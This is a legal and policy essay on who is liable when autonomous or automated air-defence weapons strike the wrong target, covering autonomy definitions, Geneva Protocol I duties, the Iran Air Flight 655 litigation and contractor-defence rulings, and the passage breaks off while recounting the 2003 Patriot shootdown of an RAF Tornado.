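# Operator Training and the Duty to Supervise Autonomous Weapons: Who Is Liable When a Machine Picks the Wrong Target

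## Operators, supervision and the routes to liability

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The operator is the person who runs the weapon or the platform that carries it, including a person who only watches the system and can stop it. Armed forces have had weapons with some of this capacity for decades, many of them designed to shoot down missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for a crew to handle unaided. Some attack drones now have similar functions.

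Forces that field autonomous weapons commonly keep a person in charge of them. That operator has a duty to supervise, which means watching the system closely enough to notice a wrong decision and stop it in time. When the weapon hits an airliner or a friendly jet, courts and military inquiries have to decide whether the operator failed, whether anyone in that position could have prevented the strike, and whether a commander, a manufacturer or the state should be held responsible instead. They draw on the law of war crimes, negligence, product defects and states' responsibility to one another, hardly any of which was written for weapons that select their own targets.

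### What the operator does at each level of autonomy

On an air-defence console, each object the radar detects appears as a track, a running record of its position, height and speed. Software compares the track with stored profiles and checks whether the object has replied to identification friend or foe (IFF), the radio equipment that asks aircraft to identify themselves. It then labels the track friendly, unknown or hostile. If an object appears 30 kilometres away and the battery has to fire before it comes within 20 kilometres, the crew has 40 seconds when the object is closing at 250 metres a second, about the speed of an airliner. The crew has about 13 seconds if the object is a missile flying three times as fast.

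What the operator does in those seconds depends on the level of autonomy. The debate mostly uses the definitions in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The software may find, track and rank objects, but the missile does not launch until the operator selects a target. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system starts the attack by itself, but the operator can stop it before unacceptable damage occurs. The Pentagon classes it as autonomous because it can fire without anyone's approval. If no one supervises the system, the operator can only choose beforehand where to switch it on, for how long, and against what. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these levels to the more popular terms human "in",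 "on" and "out of" the loop.

Liability depends heavily on what happens when the operator does nothing. If an operator hesitates for 40 seconds, a semi-autonomous system does not fire, but a supervised one launches the missile. A prosecutor can point to an act by the operator in the semi-autonomous case but only to an omission in the supervised case. An omission is a fault only if the person had a duty to act and a real chance of doing so.

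The distinction between a weapon that fires automatically and one that leaves the decision to an operator is less clear in practice. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, Ford, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of Aegis, a shipborne combat system that can work either way. Even when an operator decides, the system selects the targets and supplies all the data behind the decision. Ford asks whether such a person adds anything or is "just pressing a button". The answer seems to depend on whether the operator can check the data against a second source, such as a radio call or another ship's radar, because without one it is hard to tell consent from acquiescence.

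A weapon's hardware does not determine the level of autonomy at which it is used. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", and they can carry out a whole mission by themselves. Yet according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target. A weapon capable of autonomy is therefore used, by policy, as a semi-autonomous one. An inquiry cannot rely on the product description and has to establish which mode the crew was using at the moment of the attack.

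An operator may select a group instead of a single target, but under the Pentagon's definition it must be a particular group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, rather than all aircraft of a given model. An operator who sets the console to fire at anything that flies like a cruise missile has not selected a target under this definition and has activated an autonomous weapon. In a harder case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether anyone selected those tanks, or whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones hit the wrong one.

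AI decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to approve but do not fire themselves, fit the directive's definitions poorly. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The definitions may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

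### Training, experience and response

Governments describe the human role in terms that make it hard to judge anyone's conduct. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the United Kingdom asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ even between functions of the same weapon. That flexibility may be sensible, but it gives an inquiry little to work with after a mistaken attack.

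The inquiry must judge a person's conduct against a standard of care, meaning the level of skill and attention expected of them. No treaty sets out this standard for weapon operators in one place, but the expectations fall into three parts.

Training should teach operators what the system does and how it fails. They should know which features of a track make the software more likely to classify it as "hostile", and that an aircraft may send no IFF reply because its equipment is off or broken. They should also know what the system will do next if nobody intervenes.

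Operators gain experience by practising hard cases. Someone who passes the course and then spends a year using software that is always right is poorly prepared for when it is wrong. Operators need to practise judging tracks where the evidence conflicts and refusing what the software proposes.

Response means noticing within the 40 seconds that something does not fit, and then acting on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt, makes noticing harder, and an operator who does notice has little time left to act.

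Operators fully control only how they respond. The armed force designs their training, and commanders largely decide how much realistic practice a crew gets between deployments. Finding that an operator reacted badly therefore does little to establish who is at fault unless we also know how the operator was prepared. An untrained operator who freezes and a well-trained one who was looking at a phone may cause the same passenger deaths, but the fault lies in different places.

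In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Dutch advisory committee on international law, Boutin (2021) questions the whole standard more radically, arguing that operators "cannot be expected to meaningfully control or supervise complex data-driven systems". If the software picks a target from millions of data points in a split second, the soldier has almost nothing to weigh in the time available. Boutin would shift attention to the people who design, test, buy and deploy the system. This goes too far for many air-defence consoles, where the crew may be able to check the label on the screen against a published air route or radio contact, but it seems right where everything the operator sees comes from the system being supervised.

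### The treaty duties behind the standard

The nearest thing to a legal basis for the standard is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added rules on the conduct of fighting to the Geneva Conventions. Three articles matter most in the treaty's text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to limit civilian harm, and must not launch an attack that they can expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. These duties also apply to defensive shots, because Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence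 or in defence".

A separate paragraph requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one. This is the closest the Protocol comes to a duty to supervise. The paragraph doesn't say who must act, so the most natural reading is that it applies to anyone who can stop the attack, including an operator who did not decide to start it. Article 57 also opens with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. A force that leaves the screen unwatched can hardly be meeting that duty, even if it objects that nothing became apparent because nobody was looking.

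Sari (2026) breaks the duty to verify into four elements. A person or system must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the object is a lawful target, and ensure that the object under attack is the one the information concerns. Little of this may be left to the operator. In the air-defence example, the radar and software gather the information, and the missile's seeker strongly influences whether the right object is hit. The operator is most likely to contribute to the second element, by doubting the label. Sari argues that definitions of autonomous weapons should concentrate on this division of labour between operator and system.

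Queguiner notes in a review of Article 57 that the precautions extend only to what is feasible. Having only forty seconds limits what the operator can feasibly do. But the people who had months to choose the system's settings, test it against civil air traffic and decide where to put it also "plan or decide", and the operator's time limit does not reduce what was feasible for them.

Two limits on Article 57 matter for air defence. First, Article 49 confines this part of the treaty largely to warfare that may affect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, a separate paragraph of Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid losses of civilian life. A warship firing at an airliner over open water falls most clearly under that looser wording. A battery firing over a city may well fall under both, because wreckage can hit people on the ground. Second, Article 57 protects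 civilians, so a crew that shoots down its own side's military aircraft has not breached it.

Article 83 obliges states to include the Conventions and the Protocol in their programmes of military instruction, and requires authorities responsible for applying them to know the text fully. This is a duty to teach the law, so an army could satisfy it with a crew that can recite Article 57 but does not know why its radar mistakes one kind of object for another. Any treaty duty to train people on the machine has to come indirectly, from the argument that relying on an operator who does not understand the console falls short of doing everything feasible to verify a target.

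Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their command and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Commanders must also make sure, in keeping with their level of responsibility, that those people know their obligations. These duties cover members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control. A weapon is not a person, so when a commander uses an autonomous system, the duties apply to the people who set it up and watch it.

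According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified Protocol I by June 2025, but the United States and Iran signed in 1977 and never ratified, and Israel never signed. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they ratify, also contains a duty to take precautions, though its exact wording is easier to dispute than a treaty's.

### Five routes from harm to liability

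A criminal trial is the most demanding route. The prosecution has to prove the accused's own act and the state of mind that the crime requires (intent, recklessness or negligence). Boutin expects that an operator with little real control would rarely have the state of mind for a war crime. The act can also be disputed. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories under which a strike by a weapon with strong AI would count as the weapon's own act. If a court accepted such a theory, the prosecution would have to find an earlier human act, probably the decision to deploy. Superiors can face charges through command responsibility, which is criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. A programmer who deliberately builds a system to break the law can also face charges. Boutin thinks prosecuting developers for anything short of deliberate wrongdoing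 would probably be scapegoating.

Military discipline has a lower threshold, because the force only has to show that a service member neglected their own duty. In the US, a service member commits dereliction of duty by failing, wilfully or through neglect, to perform a duty they knew about or should have known about. Discipline doesn't require harm to anyone outside the force, so it is a natural route after friendly fire. It can also apply to an officer who assigned a crew to the console without practice. Its weakness is that the force investigates itself, often in private, and the victims' families receive nothing from the outcome.

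Families who want compensation can sue the state. In a national court they usually have to show that someone in the state's service was careless, and the state then pays for that person's fault. Many such claims fail before a court considers whether anyone was careless. In the United States the combatant activities exception bars damages claims against the government that arise from combat in time of war, and a state sued abroad can usually plead immunity. Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that most victims would struggle to sue a user or manufacturer of fully autonomous weapons even in a functioning legal system, and that a damages award carries less condemnation than a criminal sentence. The organisation campaigns for a ban on these weapons, so it has an interest in showing that the law leaves a gap, but the immunities exist regardless.

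A family suing the manufacturer must show that something was wrong with the product or with how the company made and sold it, but need not prove the operator's guilt. The fault might be software that predictably misreads civil traffic, or a display that hides the system's uncertainty. In some legal systems, the family need only prove a defect, not carelessness. The company often blames the operator in its defence, arguing that a properly trained crew would have caught the error. A company that built what the government specified may have a further defence in American law.

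Unlike these other routes, one state's responsibility to another can arise without any individual's guilt. According to Boutin, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, even without proof of damage. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and liable to pay compensation if the case demands it. No individual has to be convicted or even identified. A state can also be responsible before a weapon is fired, if it developed or bought the weapon in breach of its duties.

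Lawyers disagree about how well the rules for attributing conduct to the state work once the machine selects the target. Boutin sees a difficulty in attributing conduct to the state when the operator lacked real control over it, but thinks the ordinary rule on state organs arguably covers supervised weapons. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the state always retains responsibility because a commander must authorise the weapon's deployment. That seems the better view, since switching the system on is an act by a member of the armed forces.

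According to the article, the real difficulty is the uncertain legal effect of mistakes, a problem that existed long before AI. If the treaty requires only feasible precautions, a state may reply that its crew took them and was still wrong, so there was no breach. The operator's training and conduct can therefore matter even here, as evidence of what precautions the state took. The injured state also needs a forum for its claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

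### Why the evidence comes from near cases

No published judgment on harm from a weapon that selected its own target was known by early December 2026, although secret or unreported proceedings may exist. This is partly because of the immunities and partly because the facts are hard to establish. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of Kargu-2 drones in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The Turkish manufacturer, STM, disputes that, according to Just Security. A claimant would have to prove that the drones acted autonomously before addressing whether anyone was at fault, and the other side would hold the software logs and mode settings that could settle the question.

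The available evidence therefore comes from situations that partly resemble the missing case. Missile crews have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft while working with automated consoles. Those incidents show how inquiries treat military operators under time pressure, but in most of them a person still chose to fire. Civil courts have dealt with drivers whose task was to watch a car that steered itself. Supervision was nearly all of those drivers' job, so the rulings give more guidance on what counts as inattention. Applying them to weapons requires care, because a driver in doubt can nearly always brake, whereas an air-defence operator who wrongly calls off an attack may lose the ship.

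## Iran Air Flight 655 and the American courts

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire and turned the firing key. Under the Pentagon's current definitions, Aegis was operating as a semi-autonomous weapon system, so a ruling that excused Rogers would not necessarily excuse someone who merely failed to stop a launch. The case is still a good place to start because the ship's computers recorded the radar measurements, which investigators could compare with what the crew believed they had seen.

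### Seven minutes

The United States sent warships to the Gulf in 1987 to escort tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. According to his report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 10:13 local time. The airliner took off four minutes later from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. It was 27 minutes late, and its route led towards the Vincennes.

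The Vincennes detected the aircraft at once, 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away. The identification operator checked a timetable of commercial flights and queried the aircraft with his IFF panel. He saw a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner sent only a civilian code throughout, and Aegis recorded only that code against its track. The operator had selected the aircraft as it left the runway, but his panel kept reading replies from the area around Bandar Abbas because its range setting did not follow the track unless he moved it by hand. Fogarty thought that an Iranian military aircraft on the ground could have sent the military code, and that atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship.

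The operator announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice line, and a colleague attached that label to the track on the large shared display. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Two men on USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, thought the aircraft was a regular passenger flight. They recalled telling an officer, but he did not remember hearing it.

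From then on the crew's picture of the aircraft drifted away from the recorded data.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis data (feet) | Events on the ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator announces a possible F-14 |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire; some operators later recalled a descent |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | The last warning on the civilian frequency goes unanswered |
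| 10:24 | 12 | 12,370 | Rogers is hearing that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves; one operator recalled 7,800 feet |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

Most of the reports that the aircraft was descending came from a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator. He used every gap on the voice line to warn the officers about the aircraft, and towards the end he was shouting. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed these reports on as fact. His own console displayed the altitude, and he could have seen at a glance that the aircraft was climbing.

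Estimates of how long Rogers had to decide depend on the starting point. The aircraft was in the air for seven minutes. Fogarty counted about three minutes and 40 seconds between the moment Rogers learned of a possible threat and his decision to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, judged that Rogers effectively had less than a minute, because the gunboats and a jammed gun held most of his attention until the aircraft was within ten miles. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. Rogers had also shown some restraint. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited because his ship had picked up no signals from a fighter's radar.

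### Equipment, expectation and training

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This was close to the opposite of automation bias, since the officers trusted their colleagues over the system's correct data. The air-defence adviser told the inquiry that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

That verdict seems a little generous to the equipment, because a system can measure everything correctly and still be badly designed for a captain with a minute to decide. The large displays in front of Rogers could not show altitude as it changed, so he depended on someone to read it out. The IFF panel could show an operator a reply from one place while he was looking at an aircraft in another. Fogarty asked the Navy to look at fixing both problems. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of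 Staff, also wanted designers to separate crucial information from the rest.

Several men remembered a descent that never happened, and Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why. They suggested "scenario fulfillment," meaning that once the coordinator felt sure an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted what he read to fit that belief. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday. American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times in the previous month, and only two of those were commercial flights. Fogarty also considered a more mundane explanation, that the coordinator had called out the distance, which was falling, and his listeners had taken it for the altitude. The inquiry never settled the matter.

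The crew's memories were unreliable in other ways too. One man recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was actually the height of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck. Crowe's first public account repeated the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had described the aircraft as diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, when it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. Without the ship's tapes, this account might well have gone uncorrected.

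Fogarty found the crew adequately trained, but his own facts make that hard to accept without qualification. The Navy sent the Vincennes to the Gulf at a few days' notice, and the ship missed two exercises that crews bound for the region normally completed. The crew made up some of the missed training off the Philippines, where one exercise required them to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic. The briefing on arrival covered commercial flights only in general terms. Rogers had also moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him, which left the ship's own air-defence post to someone who had not finished qualifying for it. Crist thought this removed a second check on the reports reaching the captain.

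Fogarty recommended that crews train amid real or simulated civilian traffic, for instance with some target drones flown on airliners' flight paths. "Adequately trained" therefore seems to have meant that the crew met the Navy's requirements, which did too little to test the skill that mattered on 3 July. An inquiry that judges a crew by the force's own training requirements can clear everyone involved, including the people who set inadequate requirements.

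### The withdrawn letter of censure

Fogarty, who served on Crist's staff, recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone. Crist agreed that Rogers had decided correctly on the information he had, but issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for failing to make sure that what he told the captain was accurate. The sanction was very mild because such letters are private and stay out of the officer's record. Crowe still opposed it because he did not think the officer was culpable, and he argued that after so much publicity the letter could no longer serve as a private lesson. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the letter, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

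Crowe's main reason was that officers in battle have to rely on their subordinates and cannot check every piece of data. That is persuasive for Rogers, who was fighting gunboats, but less so for the officer whose job was to assess the air threat. In the same document, Crowe wrote that this officer or the ship's air-defence coordinator should confirm important reports, such as one of descending altitude, but he declined to apply that standard of care.

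He was stricter with the airliner, calling its failure to monitor the civilian distress frequency "significantly negligent". Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and climb to listen, and that the Navy's warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

### Two routes to the same dismissal

Families of four passengers sued the US government and 12 companies that had supplied the ship or its equipment. In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), a judge of the US District Court for the Central District of California treated the dispute as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the President or Congress. The families said they accepted the President's decision to send ships to the Gulf and objected only to how carelessly the Navy had carried it out. The judge refused to separate the decision from the way it was carried out. Quoting an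 earlier ruling, he added that courts lack standards for deciding whether a force took reasonable care in combat.

That last point is doubtful on the facts of this case. By 1989 the Navy had published a report identifying the reading the adviser should have checked and the post that lacked a qualified officer, so a court would not have had to invent a standard.

In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the political-question argument, but the relatives still lost. The court noted that judges had reviewed wartime seizures of ships since at least 1900. Judges who award damages after the event are not telling a commander how to fight. The political-question argument therefore did not bar the case, but the relatives also needed Congress's consent, because nobody can sue the United States without it.

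The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims against the government, but its combatant activities exception bars claims arising from combat "during time of war". Congress had never declared war on Iran. The judges held that a period of significant armed conflict was enough, and that the repeated fighting between American and Iranian forces in the Gulf qualified. The relatives also relied on a second statute, which covers harm done by government ships and contains no such exception. The judges read one into it because the Tort Claims Act's reference to naval forces would otherwise have had almost no effect.

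The judges gave three reasons for the rule. The threat of damages makes people careful, and Congress would not want sailors to be cautious when survival may depend on boldness. War harms countless innocent people, so it would make little sense to compensate only the few whose injuries came from carelessness rather than deliberate violence. Damages also punish, and few Americans would want to punish their own forces for acts of self-defence.

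On this reading, how well the crew performed makes no difference. The judges said the government would have been immune even if the crew had known the target was an airliner, as long as the shot served a military purpose. No court ever considered the adviser's console or the missed exercises.

The claim against the makers of Aegis alleged design defects. Companies do not share the government's immunity, so the court needed another ground. It held that the exception also reflects a rule that, in combat, neither the armed forces nor their suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom force is directed. Awarding damages against the manufacturers would have created a duty that Congress meant to exclude, so federal law displaced the claim.

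The passengers became targets only through the mistake they were suing over. The court answered that the aircraft had left a shared military airport, flown near a combat zone and failed to identify itself as civilian. Those facts might limit what a careful crew could do, but they do not obviously show that the crew, or the designer of its display, owed the passengers no care at all. Under *Koohi*, the law-of-war duty to take precautions remains, but the families cannot claim damages for its breach.

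### What contractors can still argue

The manufacturers already had a narrower defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which the US Supreme Court summarises in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). A Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. Because nobody can sue the government for choosing a design, the Court did not want plaintiffs to attack the same choice by suing the manufacturer.

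The resulting government contractor defence applies only if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers in those specifications. The defence generally fails if the product is a stock model or the specifications did not address the alleged defect.

Applying this test to Aegis would have required the Ninth Circuit to consider whether the Navy had approved a large display that did not show altitude and whether the companies had warned of the risk, but the court's ruling in *Koohi* made those questions unnecessary.

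*Hencely* casts doubt on that shortcut. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed through the contractor Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. The wounded included Winston Hencely, an American soldier who had confronted him. Military rules required Fluor to keep the operative in constant view whenever he was away from his work site. The Army found that Fluor's supervisors poorly understood who was responsible for watching him, and that he went undetected for nearly an hour on the day of the attack. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's negligence suit because it arose from combatant activities.

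The Supreme Court heard the case on 3 November 2025 and reversed the dismissal on 22 April 2026, by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the combatant activities exception does not itself cover contractors. Federal law may protect a company that followed the government's instructions, but it does not block a suit over conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised. The ruling does not change the government's own immunity, and Hencely still has to prove his case.

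The effect is clearest for companies that run weapon systems. Suppose a contract requires two certified operators to watch an air-defence console, and the company leaves an uncertified person there alone. If the weapon then hits American troops, the company can no longer defeat their claim simply by showing that the incident happened in combat. The contract's training and staffing terms become evidence of what the military had authorised.

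A weapons manufacturer's liability depends largely on how closely the government specified the design. If the Army sets the exact threshold at which software labels a track hostile, *Boyle* should still protect the manufacturer. It is less clear whether *Boyle* covers software trained on data, because a buyer may specify how accurate it must be without specifying how it reaches each result. *Boyle* gives the example of an air conditioner bought for its cooling capacity, where the maker would normally remain liable for a missing safety feature. A target classifier bought for its accuracy is more like the air conditioner than the helicopter hatch. The requirement to warn also gives companies a reason to tell the armed forces how a system fails, which instructors need to know.

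The effect of *Hencely* on plaintiffs like the Flight 655 families is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone Are Not Preempted* concludes that the decision displaces the tests that several other appeals courts had used. The *Hencely* majority did not discuss *Koohi*. A manufacturer could argue that firing the missile was the Navy's decision, and that Hencely was a soldier on a base, not a target. The families could answer that they were suing over the company's design choices, not the order to fire. That answer seems stronger after *Hencely* than in 1992, at least where the government did not approve the feature in question.

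Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected that such trials would draw juries into military policy. He expected Fluor to blame the Army's decisions, demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. The concern is real and would apply to weapons too, since a manufacturer's obvious defence is that the armed forces trained the operator badly. Yet that defence would at least bring evidence about training into court. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that companies will reconsider their risks and prices. The government may therefore pay for some of the better safeguards through its contracts.

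### The settlement with Iran

Iran brought a state-responsibility claim against the United States at the International Court of Justice, filing its application on 17 May 1989, according to its written case. It alleged that the ship had destroyed the aircraft in Iranian airspace. In its pleading, the United States stressed that it had immediately announced its intention to compensate the families. It offered the money *ex gratia*, meaning without accepting any legal duty to pay.

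The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled on the merits. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians on board. The families received $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. The rest of the money settled unrelated claims between the two countries. The United States admitted no liability. President Ronald Reagan had expressed deep regret in a diplomatic note, according to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*, but the government made no formal apology.

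Families compensated by this route did better than those who sued, but the money came eight years after the deaths. The amounts depended on the victims' earnings, not on what the crew had done wrong, so the Navy could have paid the same sum however well or badly it had trained its crews.

### Immunity and the reason to train

There is a strong case for keeping courts from judging combat decisions made in the last minute before firing. Rogers had to decide whether to fire to protect his crew, and he did not know that 290 strangers were aboard the plane. A captain who also worries about a lawsuit may wait too long, and jurors who know the outcome will find it hard to imagine his uncertainty. A trial might also reveal to an enemy how a ship's crew tells friend from foe.

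This reasoning applies with less force to decisions that the Navy made months earlier. The people who planned the fleet's exercises and accepted a display without altitude were not under fire. Liability for those choices would not make a sailor hesitate at the console, and it might lead the Navy to prepare its crews better. But the exception covers any claim "arising out of" combat, so it applies to decisions about training as well as the decision to fire. In *Koohi* the judges considered whether damages would make sailors too cautious, but did not consider this possible benefit.

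Armed forces still have reasons to improve. They want to win and to avoid killing their own people, and a disaster on this scale damages the country's reputation. Fogarty proposed changes to equipment and training without a court order. However, these incentives are weakest when the victims are foreigners and the force can describe the event as a tragic accident. Improvement also depends on commanders choosing to act on an inquiry's recommendations, and American air-defence crews later shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and 2024.

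*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a reply by the philosophers Simpson and Müller to the worry that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible. They argue that not every event has a responsible person, and that what matters may be how a society distributes the risk. That is a fair point about blame, but someone still bears the loss, and after *Koohi* it was the passengers' families unless the United States chose to pay.

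### War torts as a reply

In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) starts from the same gap in criminal law as Boutin. An autonomous weapon may destroy an airliner without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Command responsibility does not easily fill this gap, because a commander cannot punish a weapon and, even when watching it in real time, may be unable to call off an attack that happens faster than a person can react.

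Crootof does not want to stretch the criminal law to cover such cases. She proposes a category for war similar to the tort, a civil wrong usually remedied by compensation rather than punishment. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of the law of war for which the state is responsible, whether or not any individual has committed a crime. Prosecutors would still deal with the commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a city, and the state would be liable for harm that nobody intended.

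This proposal addresses one concern raised in *Koohi*, because the operator would not be the defendant. It also puts the cost on the institution that chooses the equipment and designs the training. But it might not have helped the Flight 655 families. The United States maintained that it had acted lawfully in self-defence, and it could have argued that a reasonable mistake was not a violation. The families would then have had to prove that the Navy's preparation was inadequate, using records that the Navy held.

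A stricter version could make the state pay whenever its weapon hits a protected target, even if the state took care. Families would no longer need the training records to claim, and the state would save money by preventing mistakes. But a tribunal would not need to examine how the crew had prepared, so other armed forces would learn less from the judgment. A workable scheme might pay the families first and then hold a separate inquiry into the training. The inquiry would need members from outside the force under investigation and access to the ship's data, and a right to compensation alone would not provide either.

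## Friendly fire by Patriot crews in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

The officers on the Vincennes believed their colleagues over a combat system that was right. American air-defence crews have since made nearly the opposite mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Army Patriot crews accepted false missile warnings and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another F/A-18 over the Red Sea while the ship's identification equipment was failing. Most public information about fault in these cases comes from military inquiries, which examined training much more closely than the American judges did in the Flight 655 suits.

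### Automatic and semi-automatic fire

Patriot consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers, and its crews defend ground forces against aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that it can run in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's review of the 2003 incidents.

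The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. Hawley's early studies suggested that the software was too "brittle" to use against aircraft because it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles came in too fast for an operator to work through each step.

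Hawley recalls an Army "very full of itself" after that war. It then cut the training and experience level of its Patriot crews. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about automatic operation, but he failed to persuade the people who designed the system and its training.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, on its radar display. The missile appeared to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide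 whether to fire. The battery fired, and its missile killed both airmen instantly.

Patriot's software identifies missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It did not say in its summary whether the Army or Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, had chosen them. Under *Boyle*, whether a manufacturer is open to a claim could depend largely on who made that choice.

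Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's encrypted IFF before engine start, but the Board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

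The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon was selecting its own targets. The Board thought a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

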